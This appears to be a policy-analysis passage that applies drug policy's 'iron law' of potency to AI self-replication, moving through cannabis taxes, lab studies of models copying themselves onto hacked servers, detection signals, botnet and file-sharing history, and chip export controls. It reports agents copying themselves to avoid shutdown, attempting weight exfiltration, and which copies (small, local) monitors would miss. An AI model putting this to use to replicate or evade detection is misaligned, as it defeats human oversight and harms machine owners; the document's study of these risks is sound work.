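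Paul Armentano of NORML makes the best case on the other side. He points out in *High-Potency Cannabis Fuels State Debates Over Psychosis And Addiction Risks* (Watford, 2026) that flower still outsells every other product and is among the weakest on the shelf, which he takes to mean that most people don't want very strong cannabis. But flower buyers seem to prefer the stronger kind. Laferla found that Californians bought 6 percent more units of flower labeled 28 to 30 percent THC than of flower labeled 25 to 27 percent, although shops offered fewer such products and charged 8 percent more for them. At the midpoints of those ranges, the stronger flower has almost 12 percent more THC, so it is still slightly cheaper per milligram of THC.

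Heavy users help explain this preference. A fifth of a typical shop's customers account for more than half of its monthly sales, and they favor high-THC products. Labeling rules may strengthen the preference by giving every buyer a number to compare, even though THC can vary by as much as a third within a single plant, according to MJBizDaily's *Why can’t the marijuana industry shake its THC addiction?* (2025).

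### Taxes by weight and taxes by THC

Legal markets can also favor strong cannabis, because a tax per ounce has the same effect that the iron law attributes to smuggling costs, though a tax per milligram of THC doesn't.

States have taxed cannabis both by weight and by THC content. California's former cultivation tax was $9.65 per ounce of flower. Connecticut's 2021 legalization law set a tax of 0.625 cents per milligram of THC in flower. The table applies both taxes to an ounce of weak flower and an ounce of strong flower, counting 10 milligrams of THC as a dose.

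| | 15% THC | 30% THC |
|---|---|---|
| Doses in an ounce | 425 | 850 |
| California tax per ounce | $9.65 | $9.65 |
| California tax per dose | 2.3 cents | 1.1 cents |
| Connecticut tax per ounce | $26.58 | $53.16 |
| Connecticut tax per dose | 6.25 cents | 6.25 cents |

Doubling a crop's potency halved the tax on each dose in California but left it unchanged in Connecticut.

California's tax, however, gave strong flower an advantage of only about 1.1 cents a dose. Kilmer and colleagues found that the median price of a dose was less than 30 cents in most counties. The saving would be about 4 percent of the price at 30 cents and about 8 percent at 15 cents. That might influence some growers, but it probably doesn't explain why Californians buy so many vapes. California abolished the tax in 2022, and flower potency later fell, as the freight argument would predict. But the fall is weak evidence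 for that argument because it coincided with the trouble over laboratory tests.

Limits on purchases can have a similar effect. A customer limited to one ounce per purchase can take home twice as many doses by choosing flower that is twice as strong. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Federal Regulation of Cannabis for Public Health in the United States* (2024) calculates that every legal state allows purchases of more than 500 doses, so few buyers probably need stronger flower to get enough doses.

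The center argues that taxes on potency encourage moderate use better than taxes on price or weight. A potency tax removes the advantage that a weight tax gives strong products, but it makes weak products cheaper per dose only if the rate rises with potency. A Washington legislator proposed a higher tax on products with more THC, but the bill failed, and Watford reports that the industry opposed most of the legislator's proposals on strong cannabis. A tax on THC also gives growers a reason to report less of it, which might counteract the pressure to inflate labels.

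Some states cap potency. In 2026, Connecticut voted to drop its 35 percent cap on flower and reinstated it weeks later, but it removed its 70 percent cap on concentrates. The flower cap probably changes little, because few plants would exceed 35 percent without it. The concentrate cap had ruled out products that people were buying elsewhere.

### What a rise in potency can prove

A rise in potency shows that growers could produce stronger cannabis and that people would buy it, but not how strong cannabis would have been under a different law.

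Suppose that better breeding adds ten percentage points to cannabis potency over twenty years in every state, and that enforcement adds another two where cannabis is banned. Starting from 4 percent, potency reaches 16 percent in a state with a ban and 14 percent in a state where cannabis is legal. Someone who looked only at the state with the ban would wrongly credit the ban with all twelve points, while someone who looked only at the legal state would wrongly conclude that bans have no effect. Only comparing the two states shows that the ban added two points.

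Even that comparison reflects more than the need to hide cannabis. Legal growers can also run large facilities, advertise and sell extracts openly, all of which may raise potency. Enforcement might therefore push growers toward stronger cannabis even if legalization has a larger effect in the same direction. Sevigny and colleagues measured the combined effect and found that potency rose where the law allowed dispensaries.

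## What does an AI need to copy itself, and what could a limit restrict?

The iron law could apply to AI only if a self-copying system has something bulky to move or hide. Self-copying, or self-replication, means an AI system installs a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. Researchers have seen AI systems do this in tests. The bulkiest thing a system has to move is a set of files, which can range from less than ten gigabytes to more than a thousand.

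### The parts of a working copy

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, define a successful copy as one that runs, works separately from the original and can do everything the original can. Moving files to a second machine isn't enough, because nothing there is running yet. A second program that sends requests to the original's model doesn't qualify either, because switching off that model would stop both.

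A working copy needs the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. It also needs software, usually one program that runs the model and an agent program that carries out the model's commands and reports the results. Both need a machine with enough memory, normally on graphics processors (GPUs). The copy must keep its access to that machine, which costs money unless the system uses it without the owner's permission.

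The weights are the hardest of these to replace. Anyone can download agent programs and the software that runs models. Some developers, including Alibaba and Moonshot in China, also publish the weights of many of their models, known as "open-weight" models. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private, so a system based on one of those would first have to copy its weights from the company's servers.

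### How much memory a copy needs

The memory needed to hold a model's weights is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Developers often release weights at two bytes per parameter. Users can compress the parameters to one byte or half a byte each, usually with some loss of quality.

| Model | Parameters | At two bytes | At one byte | At half a byte |
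|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 billion | 30 GB | 15 GB | 7 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 14 GB |
| A typical 32B model | 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

The largest open-weight model tested in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters to produce each word or word fragment, which reduces the computing it needs. This doesn't reduce the storage it needs, because the model uses different parameters each time and the machine has to keep all of them available.

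The figures in the table are minimums because a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. A machine can keep some of the weights in ordinary memory or on disk, but the model then runs much more slowly.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on the arithmetic. In that study, copies of Qwen3.5-122B took up about 119 GB, or roughly one byte per parameter, and ran on two H100s, which are data-center GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. By the same arithmetic, Kimi K2.5 would need at least 13 H100s at one byte per parameter, or at least seven at half a byte. A 32-billion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter fits on a single high-end gaming card.

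These differences also affect the rest of a copy's footprint, meaning the memory, chips, power and network traffic it uses. A one-gigabit-per-second connection transfers 16 GB in about two minutes and 1,000 GB in more than two hours. Air and colleagues estimate that renting two H100s costs $5 to $8 an hour and renting one older A100 costs $1 to $2. At those rates, running Qwen3.6-27B on one A100 for 30 days would cost about $700 to $1,400, and running Kimi K2.5 on thirteen H100s for the same period would cost about $23,000 to $37,000.

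### Early tests and the Fudan studies

In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published some of the first tests of AI agents on tasks related to acquiring resources and copying themselves. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. According to Pan and colleagues, the tests included renting a cloud server and installing a small open-weight model on it, but the agents didn't have to copy the model they were running on. OpenAI and Google later tested their own models on similar sets of separate tasks and reported little risk.

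In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai instead tested the whole process. They told two open-weight models to copy themselves on a machine that already held their weights and software. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five. In three trials, Llama didn't work out how to make a copy, sometimes because it failed to recognize that the copy needed a running model. In another failed trial, an agent shut down the program running its own model, apparently because it suspected a conflict.

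The 2025 study extended the test to 32 models, and eleven of them succeeded at least once in ten trials. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in 30 percent of its trials. The paper also gives a 10 percent success rate for 14 billion parameters, perhaps because the study also tested Microsoft's Phi-4, which is almost the same size.

Larger models generally did better, but Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, succeeded in 70 percent of trials, the same as Mistral Large, which has 123 billion. Models that scored below 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability, never succeeded.

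These experiments tested the ability to install software more than the ability to escape. In the 2025 study, Pan and colleagues gave each agent its weights, its program files and a passkey to a new virtual machine on the same physical server. The agent still needed skill to find missing software and fix errors, but nobody was trying to stop it, and it had permission to use every machine involved.

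Pan and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-72B once copied itself without being explicitly told to. The agent read a notice that a system upgrade would permanently shut it down, along with an instruction to "maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade. In response, it installed a copy of itself on another machine. This is weak evidence of a survival drive, because keeping the old system running was close to what the agent had been told to do.

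### Copying inside a cluster

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a less direct instruction in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They told agents to keep a service available on a cluster, a group of machines managed by shared software, while an automatic process kept shutting down parts of the service. To succeed fully, an agent had to set up a separate version of the service that the process wouldn't shut down.

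Seven of the 21 model versions did so at least once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, 70 percent, when run without its extended reasoning mode. The smallest successful model of known size was Qwen3-32B, at 10 percent. Many other models kept enlarging the service that the process was shutting down. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, launched extra instances in every trial but never created a separate service.

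Liu and colleagues define self-replication as including the weights, but the test seems to have required much less. The agents already had permission to send commands to the cluster, and its software could start a new instance from a single command. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so the copies must have relied on the same model on remote servers, which means they weren't separate under Pan and colleagues' definition.

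### Copying to machines without permission

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research reported more than 1,000 runs in which agents had no permission to use the target machine, a deliberately vulnerable server. The agents had to break in, install a model and its agent program there, and get the model to respond. The table shows results for the first target.

| Model | Parameters | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
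|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35 billion | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0 of 26 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 35 billion | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Not public | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not public | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |

Air and colleagues emphasize the rates that exclude refusals, which makes sense for measuring ability, especially in open-weight models, because users can remove those models' safety training. The rates for all runs better show what happened when someone simply gave the instruction.

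The Qwen models copied their own weights. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't copy theirs, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B on a machine they had broken into.

The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than the 122-billion one, but the comparison isn't exact because they used different hardware and agent programs. Two 35-billion-parameter models from successive generations make a better comparison, and only the newer one succeeded. Ability can evidently improve without a copy needing more memory.

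In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B made a chain of three copies across machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Air and colleagues gave the first agent one prompt and did not intervene after that. Each copy broke into the next machine and installed another, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The targets were much easier than most real ones because each had a known address, a planted weakness, a suitable GPU and no active defenses. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with GPUs would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they didn't test that step.

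None of these studies tested whether a model could steal its own weights from a company's protected servers. That might be the hardest step for a private model, but it isn't necessary for an open-weight model because the weights are already public. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, agents downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested it.

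### Ability and willingness

An AI system that can copy itself won't necessarily try. Air and colleagues cite tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which success at self-replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no spontaneous attempts. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents about plans to make it comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. These results suggest that attempts depend heavily on the situation.

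A model's willingness to copy itself matters less if a person tells it to. A criminal could tell an open-weight model to spread, much as people already release computer worms. A limit on self-copying therefore has to address both people who want copies and systems that might make them on their own.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they rate the case for autonomous replication as "speculative" because only one of the two studies they reviewed supported it. Their review appeared in October 2026 but covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it doesn't include Air and colleagues' results with newer models. Their broader criticism, that success in an artificial test may not carry over to real networks, still applies to those results.

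### Existing and proposed limits

The best-known proposed limit is a "red line" from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024. The signatories, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, said that AI systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help. The red line covers both exact copies and new systems of "similar or greater abilities".

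This wording restricts a system's abilities, even those it never uses. By that standard, some open-weight models crossed the line in 2024, as the title of Pan and colleagues' 2024 paper states. But it is less clear whether the wording covers weaker copies. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, installed a Qwen model, which was not an exact copy of itself and probably not similarly capable. The same doubt would apply to a large model that installed a smaller version of itself.

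Other statements from 2024 set the limit differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed forbidding any attempt at self-replication, successful or not, in a statement quoted in Pan and colleagues' 2025 paper. The ministerial statement from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit recognized that severe risks could come from a system's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, including by replicating without human approval, but it did not ban anything.

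AI companies have included self-replication in their safety rules, but two have since given it less weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version made it a checkpoint that didn't automatically require stricter safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the list of triggers for that level of safeguards. OpenAI moved self-replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer determines whether the company can release a model. Both companies made these changes while models were getting better at self-replication.

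The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. Uuk and colleagues count autonomous replication among eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. An obligation to assess a risk is much weaker than a ban on copying, and it applies to developers rather than to everyone who downloads an open-weight model.

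In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as the ability to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, which include automating AI research and getting around restrictions to hack into computers. A system that could break into servers to copy itself would presumably have the hacking trait, whether or not the bill mentions copying, but one that copied itself only to rented machines might not.

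Two other American bills focus more on monitoring. Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* would create a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to detect and prevent self-replication, among other behaviors. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would require a plan that includes proposals for continuously monitoring hardware and cloud inputs, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

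### What a limit would have to observe

A limit on ability is the easiest to check, at least for a company's own models, because evaluators can test a model before its release. But a test can miss an ability that a better agent program would bring out. Once a company releases an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw all the copies or prevent users from training it further.

Enforcing a limit on actual copying requires finding the copies. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists and rated 12 kinds of evidence that an AI system was operating outside human control. Their ratings are informed guesses because they had no confirmed real case to test them against.

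Regulators could require data centers to report who uses large groups of GPUs. The reports might reveal a copy of Kimi K2.5, which needs at least seven H100s, though many legitimate businesses use that many. They wouldn't reveal a model running on a gaming card at home.

**Hosting accounts and payments.** Cloud companies can see who rents a machine and how it is used. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for unusual bills and purchases of computing power. This could reveal an AI that opens its own accounts. But if the AI runs on a hacked server, the server's owner gets the bill and might notice only that the machine has become slow or expensive to run.

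Transferring 119 GB of weights leaves a trace in network traffic, as does scanning for other machines. But Air and colleagues point out that AI companies routinely make similar transfers, and that the agents they studied used several methods. Bollinger and colleagues consider replication across servers hard to detect from public information, but much easier if regulators can see private data.

They are more confident in watching for connections to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. This works for agents that depend on a remote model, but it would miss the copies of Qwen in Air and colleagues' tests, because each copy had its own weights and made no such connections.

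**Behavior.** Users and operators might notice an AI system doing far more than its task requires, or giving a misleading account of what it is doing. Bollinger and colleagues rate conversation logs that users share publicly as easy to collect and valuable, but a hidden copy may have no users to share its conversations. Constant activity at inhuman speed is weak evidence of an AI system, because ordinary automated programs also behave this way and an AI system could slow down to avoid notice.

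Self-copying could also outpace detection. In tests by Air and colleagues, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. They cite a security report that found companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. A chain that added one machine an hour would reach 240 machines in that time, if it could find that many suitable ones.

Finding one copy of an AI doesn't necessarily let anyone stop the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) places "rogue replication" at the edge of what rules for organizations that deploy AI agents can address. An organization can shut down the agents it runs, but it has no authority over other people's machines, and no single body has authority over all of them.

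Copies that run entirely on local machines would be the hardest to find from outside. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that less evidence is visible as AI systems move from cloud servers to local hardware. Whether limits on self-copying would push systems onto local hardware, and so favor small ones, depends on how much ability they would lose by shrinking.

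## Has enforcement made software harder to find or more compact?

No government has yet enforced a limit on AI self-copying, so the closest evidence comes from other software that costs almost nothing to copy. Lawsuits and police raids against music sharing and networks of hacked computers mostly left designs that are harder to shut down, but they aren't always harder to find, and they aren't smaller. American limits on chip exports are a better test of size. Under those limits, Chinese AI models became much cheaper to train and run, but the largest ones also got bigger.

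### File sharing after Napster

Napster, released in June 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. The songs stayed on users' computers, but the company's servers held the index of who had which songs. Within two years Napster had more than 26 million users, according to IFLA, the international federation of library associations. Record companies sued, and in February 2001 an American appeals court ruled that Napster could be liable for its users' copying. The service shut down that July.

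The lawsuit worked because Napster couldn't run without its central index. Several of the networks that replaced it had none. Gnutella, released in March 2000, passed each search from one user's computer to others. FastTrack, which people reached through programs such as Kazaa, used some of its users' computers as local indexes. When a shutdown first looked likely, *Napster Users Flee* (Townley, 2000) reported that users were already moving to networks with no company to sue.

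At first, Napster lost more users than other file-sharing services gained. ClickZ's *Napster Users Fan Out in Search of File-Swapping Apps* gives weekly audience figures for American homes. Between late May and mid-July 2001, Napster's audience fell from 4.07 million to 2.63 million, while Kazaa's rose by 142 percent, but only to 433,000. Kazaa and three other services together gained about 570,000 visitors, or 40 percent of the number Napster lost.

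By August, copying had recovered. The Dallas Observer's *Industrial Evolution* cites an estimate that people traded about 3 billion songs on the new networks that month, more than Napster's peak of 2.79 billion in February. FastTrack had as many as 600,000 users at once, and about 2.4 million by 2003.

The new networks may simply have been better. Kazaa carried video and software as well as music, while Napster handled only MP3 files. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a paper by Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft, describes vast improvements in the speed, reliability and ease of use of file copying in these years. But early Gnutella searches were inefficient and missed many files, whereas Napster's had worked well.

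OpenNap helps to show whether networks without a central index won because of lawsuits or because they carried more types of file. It was a free imitation of Napster's server software that anyone could run. It handled every type of file but kept the central index. It became popular after Napster closed, then soon declined under similar legal pressure. If users had only wanted more types of file, OpenNap could have supplied them, so the lawsuits probably helped the networks without a central index. However, programmers had released one of those networks, Gnutella, almost a year before the court ruled.

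*Resistant protocols* (2018), a history of file sharing, similarly argues that decentralized systems become mainstream when the law denies people centralized ones, and that designers should use decentralization sparingly.

None of this hid the users, because a computer had to offer a song to strangers in order to share it, and record companies could join the network and see who was sharing. According to *P2P and the Future of Private Copying* (2005), the American recording industry issued thousands of subpoenas from spring 2003 onward. Townley had expected pursuing individual users to be prohibitively expensive. BitTorrent, a later system, exposed people even more, because anyone who downloaded a file also uploaded parts of it to others. New Design Congress' *This is fine* describes how this design made BitTorrent hard to attack legally but made ordinary downloaders targets.

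*P2P and the Future of Private Copying* argues that the industry's tactics partly backfired by driving copying underground. Some copying surely became less visible. Biddle and colleagues count copied discs and passwords swapped by email as part of the same activity, and nobody watching Kazaa would have seen those. But people still traded billions of music files a month in 2005, so many of them evidently felt no need to hide.

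The files didn't shrink either. People were already compressing songs into MP3s before Napster because connections were slow, and the videos on Kazaa were far larger than songs. The lawsuits didn't make large files riskier to share than small ones, so the freight argument doesn't predict smaller files.

Music piracy later declined, probably more because of cheap, convenient legal services such as Apple's iTunes Store (2003) and Spotify (2008) than because of the lawsuits. It is hard to be sure, because the lawsuits and the legal services overlapped in time. Napster and Kazaa later became the names of paid subscription services.

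### Botnets without central servers

A botnet is a network of infected computers under one controller, who might use it to send spam or flood a website with traffic. Early botnets took orders from a central server. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of how botnets communicate, explains that defenders who find and shut down that server disable the whole network. As these shutdowns became common, controllers moved to designs in which infected machines pass orders to one another, according to *Review of Peer-to-Peer Botnets and Detection Mechanisms* (2022).

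Shutdowns were probably not the only reason botnets became decentralized. Botnets had also grown, and infected machines constantly drop out as their owners clean them or turn them off for the night. Such losses disrupt a decentralized network less.

Botnets without central servers are also easier to spot in one respect. *Command & Control* warns that their resilience "comes at the cost of stealth", because defenders can look for the unusual pattern of connections between infected machines. Orders also take longer to spread. Controllers who abandoned central servers therefore gave up some secrecy and speed to get a network that could survive a raid. Cowan's smugglers, by contrast, survived by having less to find. However, researchers can study only the botnets that someone has detected, so the best-hidden ones are missing from this evidence.

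Some takedowns had lasting effects. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examined police action against websites that sell attacks on other websites. The first wave eliminated half of the services it targeted, and those that came back drew far less traffic than before, though the paper found limited effects overall. Other takedowns failed quickly. LockBit, a group that locks victims' files and demands a ransom, reappeared one week after an international police operation.

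*Marked for Disruption* (2021) reviews earlier research on botnet takedowns. When McColo, a hosting company that spammers relied on, went offline in 2008, spam fell significantly at a British internet provider. But the review also cites a finding that most takedowns had very little effect after six weeks.

Defenders took over the addresses that machines infected by Conficker, a large botnet, contacted for orders. Millions of machines were still infected years later, but an infected machine is much less dangerous when it no longer gets orders. A complete copy of an AI system wouldn't depend on a controller, so cutting it off from one wouldn't disable it in the same way.

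Botnets can't show whether enforcement favors compact software, because the programs that infect computers are usually so small that shrinking them would hardly help to hide them.

### DeepSeek and the chip export controls

AI models are big enough for size to matter. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The controls make computing power scarce, but they don't ban any model, and many Chinese developers publish their weights openly. The controls are therefore more like limits on drug precursors than a ban on drugs.

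The case that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient rests largely on DeepSeek-V3, a model DeepSeek released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its training at 2.788 million GPU hours, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. Meta reported 30.84 million GPU hours for Llama 3.1 405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that some improvements in algorithms help even when computing power is extremely limited, so AI progress could continue under hardware controls.

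*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the strongest version of the claim, calling the controls a "selection pressure" that forced developers to be efficient. It cites an estimate from RAND, an American research organization, that Chinese models cost one-sixth to one-tenth as much to run as comparable American models.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), written by DeepSeek's engineers, gives more direct evidence. They trained the model on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made to comply with the export rules, with the speed of the links between chips cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The engineers therefore avoided splitting individual calculations across chips during training, and scheduled the work so that chips could keep calculating while data moved between them. The controls affected how DeepSeek trained its model, but these changes partly made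 up for a worse chip, so they don't prove training was cheaper than it would have been with a better one.

Most of DeepSeek-V3's saving over Llama seems to come from its "mixture of experts" design, which Kimi K2.5 shares. A model of this type uses only some of its parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, while Llama uses all 405 billion, or about 11 times as many. Llama also took about 11 times as many GPU hours to train, on a similar amount of text. The technique predates the controls. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a 2020 model of this type with more than 600 billion parameters.

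The best-known objection is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, an American rival. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year across the industry. On that trend, matching the American models of a year earlier should have cost a quarter to a third as much. DeepSeek-V3 was also somewhat weaker than those models, which Amodei counted as another factor of two, so an eighth of the cost would have been normal. Eight times DeepSeek's figure is about $45 million, roughly in line with the few tens of millions that Amodei said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost.

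Amodei also doubted that DeepSeek was very short of computing power, since it reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls, and the fourfold figure is only a guess. Even so, the objection is serious, because if costs were falling anyway, their fall in China needs no special explanation. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* takes a middle position, attributing the Chinese interest in efficiency partly to limited computing power and partly to limited capital and the government's priorities.

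### Chinese models in 2026

Amodei predicted that developers would spend any savings on training larger and better models. This prediction is easier to check, and the sizes of leading Chinese models fit it. The table uses figures from the sources above, from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

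| Model | Year | Total parameters | Parameters used at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,040 billion | 33 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 billion | 49 billion |
| GLM-5.4 | 2026 | 750 billion | Not given |
| GLM-5.5 | Not yet released | About 3,000 billion | Not given |

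V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3 but uses only a third more at any moment. DeepSeek stores many of V4's parameters at half a byte each, so the files grew less than the parameter count. But even if all of its parameters were stored that way, V4-Pro would need 800 GB, compared with 671 GB for V3 at one byte per parameter.

This is roughly what a shortage of computing power should produce. Larger models occupy more chips, so the controls discourage size somewhat, but a developer short of computing power has more reason to cut computation than file size. On very long texts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per word fragment that the company's previous model needed, although its files are larger.

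Some Chinese models did become more compact for their ability. In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Flash's base version beats the previous model's on most benchmarks, and Z.AI says its GLM-5.4 model performs as well as models with two or three trillion parameters. But capable models have been shrinking outside China too, so these cases don't show that the controls were responsible.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for a response across Chinese research as a whole. They found that after October 2022, the number of Chinese papers on efficiency, compression and running AI on small devices rose relative to the number of American ones. Because they compared numbers of papers rather than shares of each country's research, the rise could reflect faster overall growth in Chinese research rather than a shift toward these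 topics.

They also found that developers in China copied more code for language models around the dates of major American policy decisions. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American developers. The study inferred location from the time of day, so it counted developers from every other country as either Chinese or American. If the difference is real, it suggests that the controls encouraged people to run models they could keep and modify themselves, though such models can be of any size.

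Efficiency may have helped Chinese developers keep up. Since 2023 their models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to the research group Epoch AI. A 2026 article in Lawfare argues that the attempt to hold China back may have sped up the loss of the American lead. But Chinese companies have also learned from stronger models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation saves computing power whether or not chips are scarce.

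A stricter American rule took effect on November 19, 2026, requiring licenses to give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centers abroad. Four days later, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, while GLM-5.5, which is about four times as large, was behind schedule. The rule came too late to have influenced GLM-5.4's design, although the sequence looks like a restriction favoring a smaller model. The Business Times' sources attribute GLM-5.5's delay partly to American companies' measures against distillation.

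So far, the shortage seems to have led to delays and rationing more than to smaller models. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that DeepSeek cut off long conversations for non-paying users. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say China also has more reason to develop its own advanced chips.

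The controls gave people a reason to hide chips rather than models. Amodei pointed out that if DeepSeek had any H100s, someone must have smuggled them, although Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the rules. Amodei also thought a million chips might be too hard to smuggle. Renting chips in a foreign data center avoids that problem because only data has to cross the border.

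## Would limits on AI self-copying favor small, hidden systems?

Export controls made chips scarce for Chinese developers, but nobody was searching for their models. Under a limit on self-copying, inspectors would look for the copies, so copies that are hard to find would have an advantage. Whether small copies would benefit depends mostly on what the inspectors penalize. A rule that covers only large sites would favor small systems, but a charge on every chip or copy could favor large ones.

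No published study seems to apply the iron law to AI in detail, so the argument is an extrapolation from drug policy, with evidence for only some of its steps.

### The argument in four steps

1. A limit makes detection costly. If the authorities find a forbidden copy, they shut it down, and whoever runs it may lose money, equipment or their freedom.
2. Inspectors are less likely to notice a copy with a small footprint.
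3. Small copies therefore run for longer before anyone shuts them down.
4. Copies that run for longer make more copies, and people who want to run one pick a small model in the first place. Either way, small systems make up a growing share of the copies still running.

The first step holds whenever someone enforces the limit. The second holds for only some kinds of evidence. Larger models need more chips and longer file transfers, but a break-in at a stranger's server or an unusual payment looks much the same whatever the model's size.

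The third step assumes that being hard to find matters more than being capable. The fourth step combines human choice and natural selection, which need different evidence.

### Choice and natural selection

People can respond to a limit before the authorities catch anyone. A criminal who plans to release copies can weigh the risks and choose a small model, much as Cowan's smugglers chose a small package. An AI system that plans ahead could also install a model smaller than its own.

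Natural selection can favor some copies over others without anyone planning it. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that copies that "better evade detection, make money more efficiently, or resist interference" will outcompete the others, but they don't claim that these copies will be small. Evading detection and making money might even favor different sizes, if small copies are harder to find but large ones earn more.

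*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists three conditions for natural selection, taken from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and the different variants must spread at different rates. Self-copying in tests so far hardly meets the first two conditions with respect to size. A model that copies its weights exactly makes a copy of the same size, so the copies don't vary. Claude Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model instead of itself, so it didn't pass on its own size. Sizes could vary if some copies compressed their weights more than others, or if people released models of several sizes.

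Selection could favor small copies even without enforcement, because small files transfer faster and far more machines have one good graphics card than seven H100s. So if small copies came to dominate, the limit might not be the cause.

In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) compares safeguards on AI with antimicrobial drugs, which can clear susceptible microbes but leave resistant strains to cause later infections. But Cadotte also says that evidence of evolution in a deployed population would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. Nobody has yet shown this for differences in size.

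The number of successors a copy leaves depends on its ability as well as its secrecy. Suppose a large copy succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts to copy itself, but inspectors remove it after two attempts. It leaves an average of 1.6 successors. A small copy that succeeds 20 percent of the time would have to last for eight attempts to match that.

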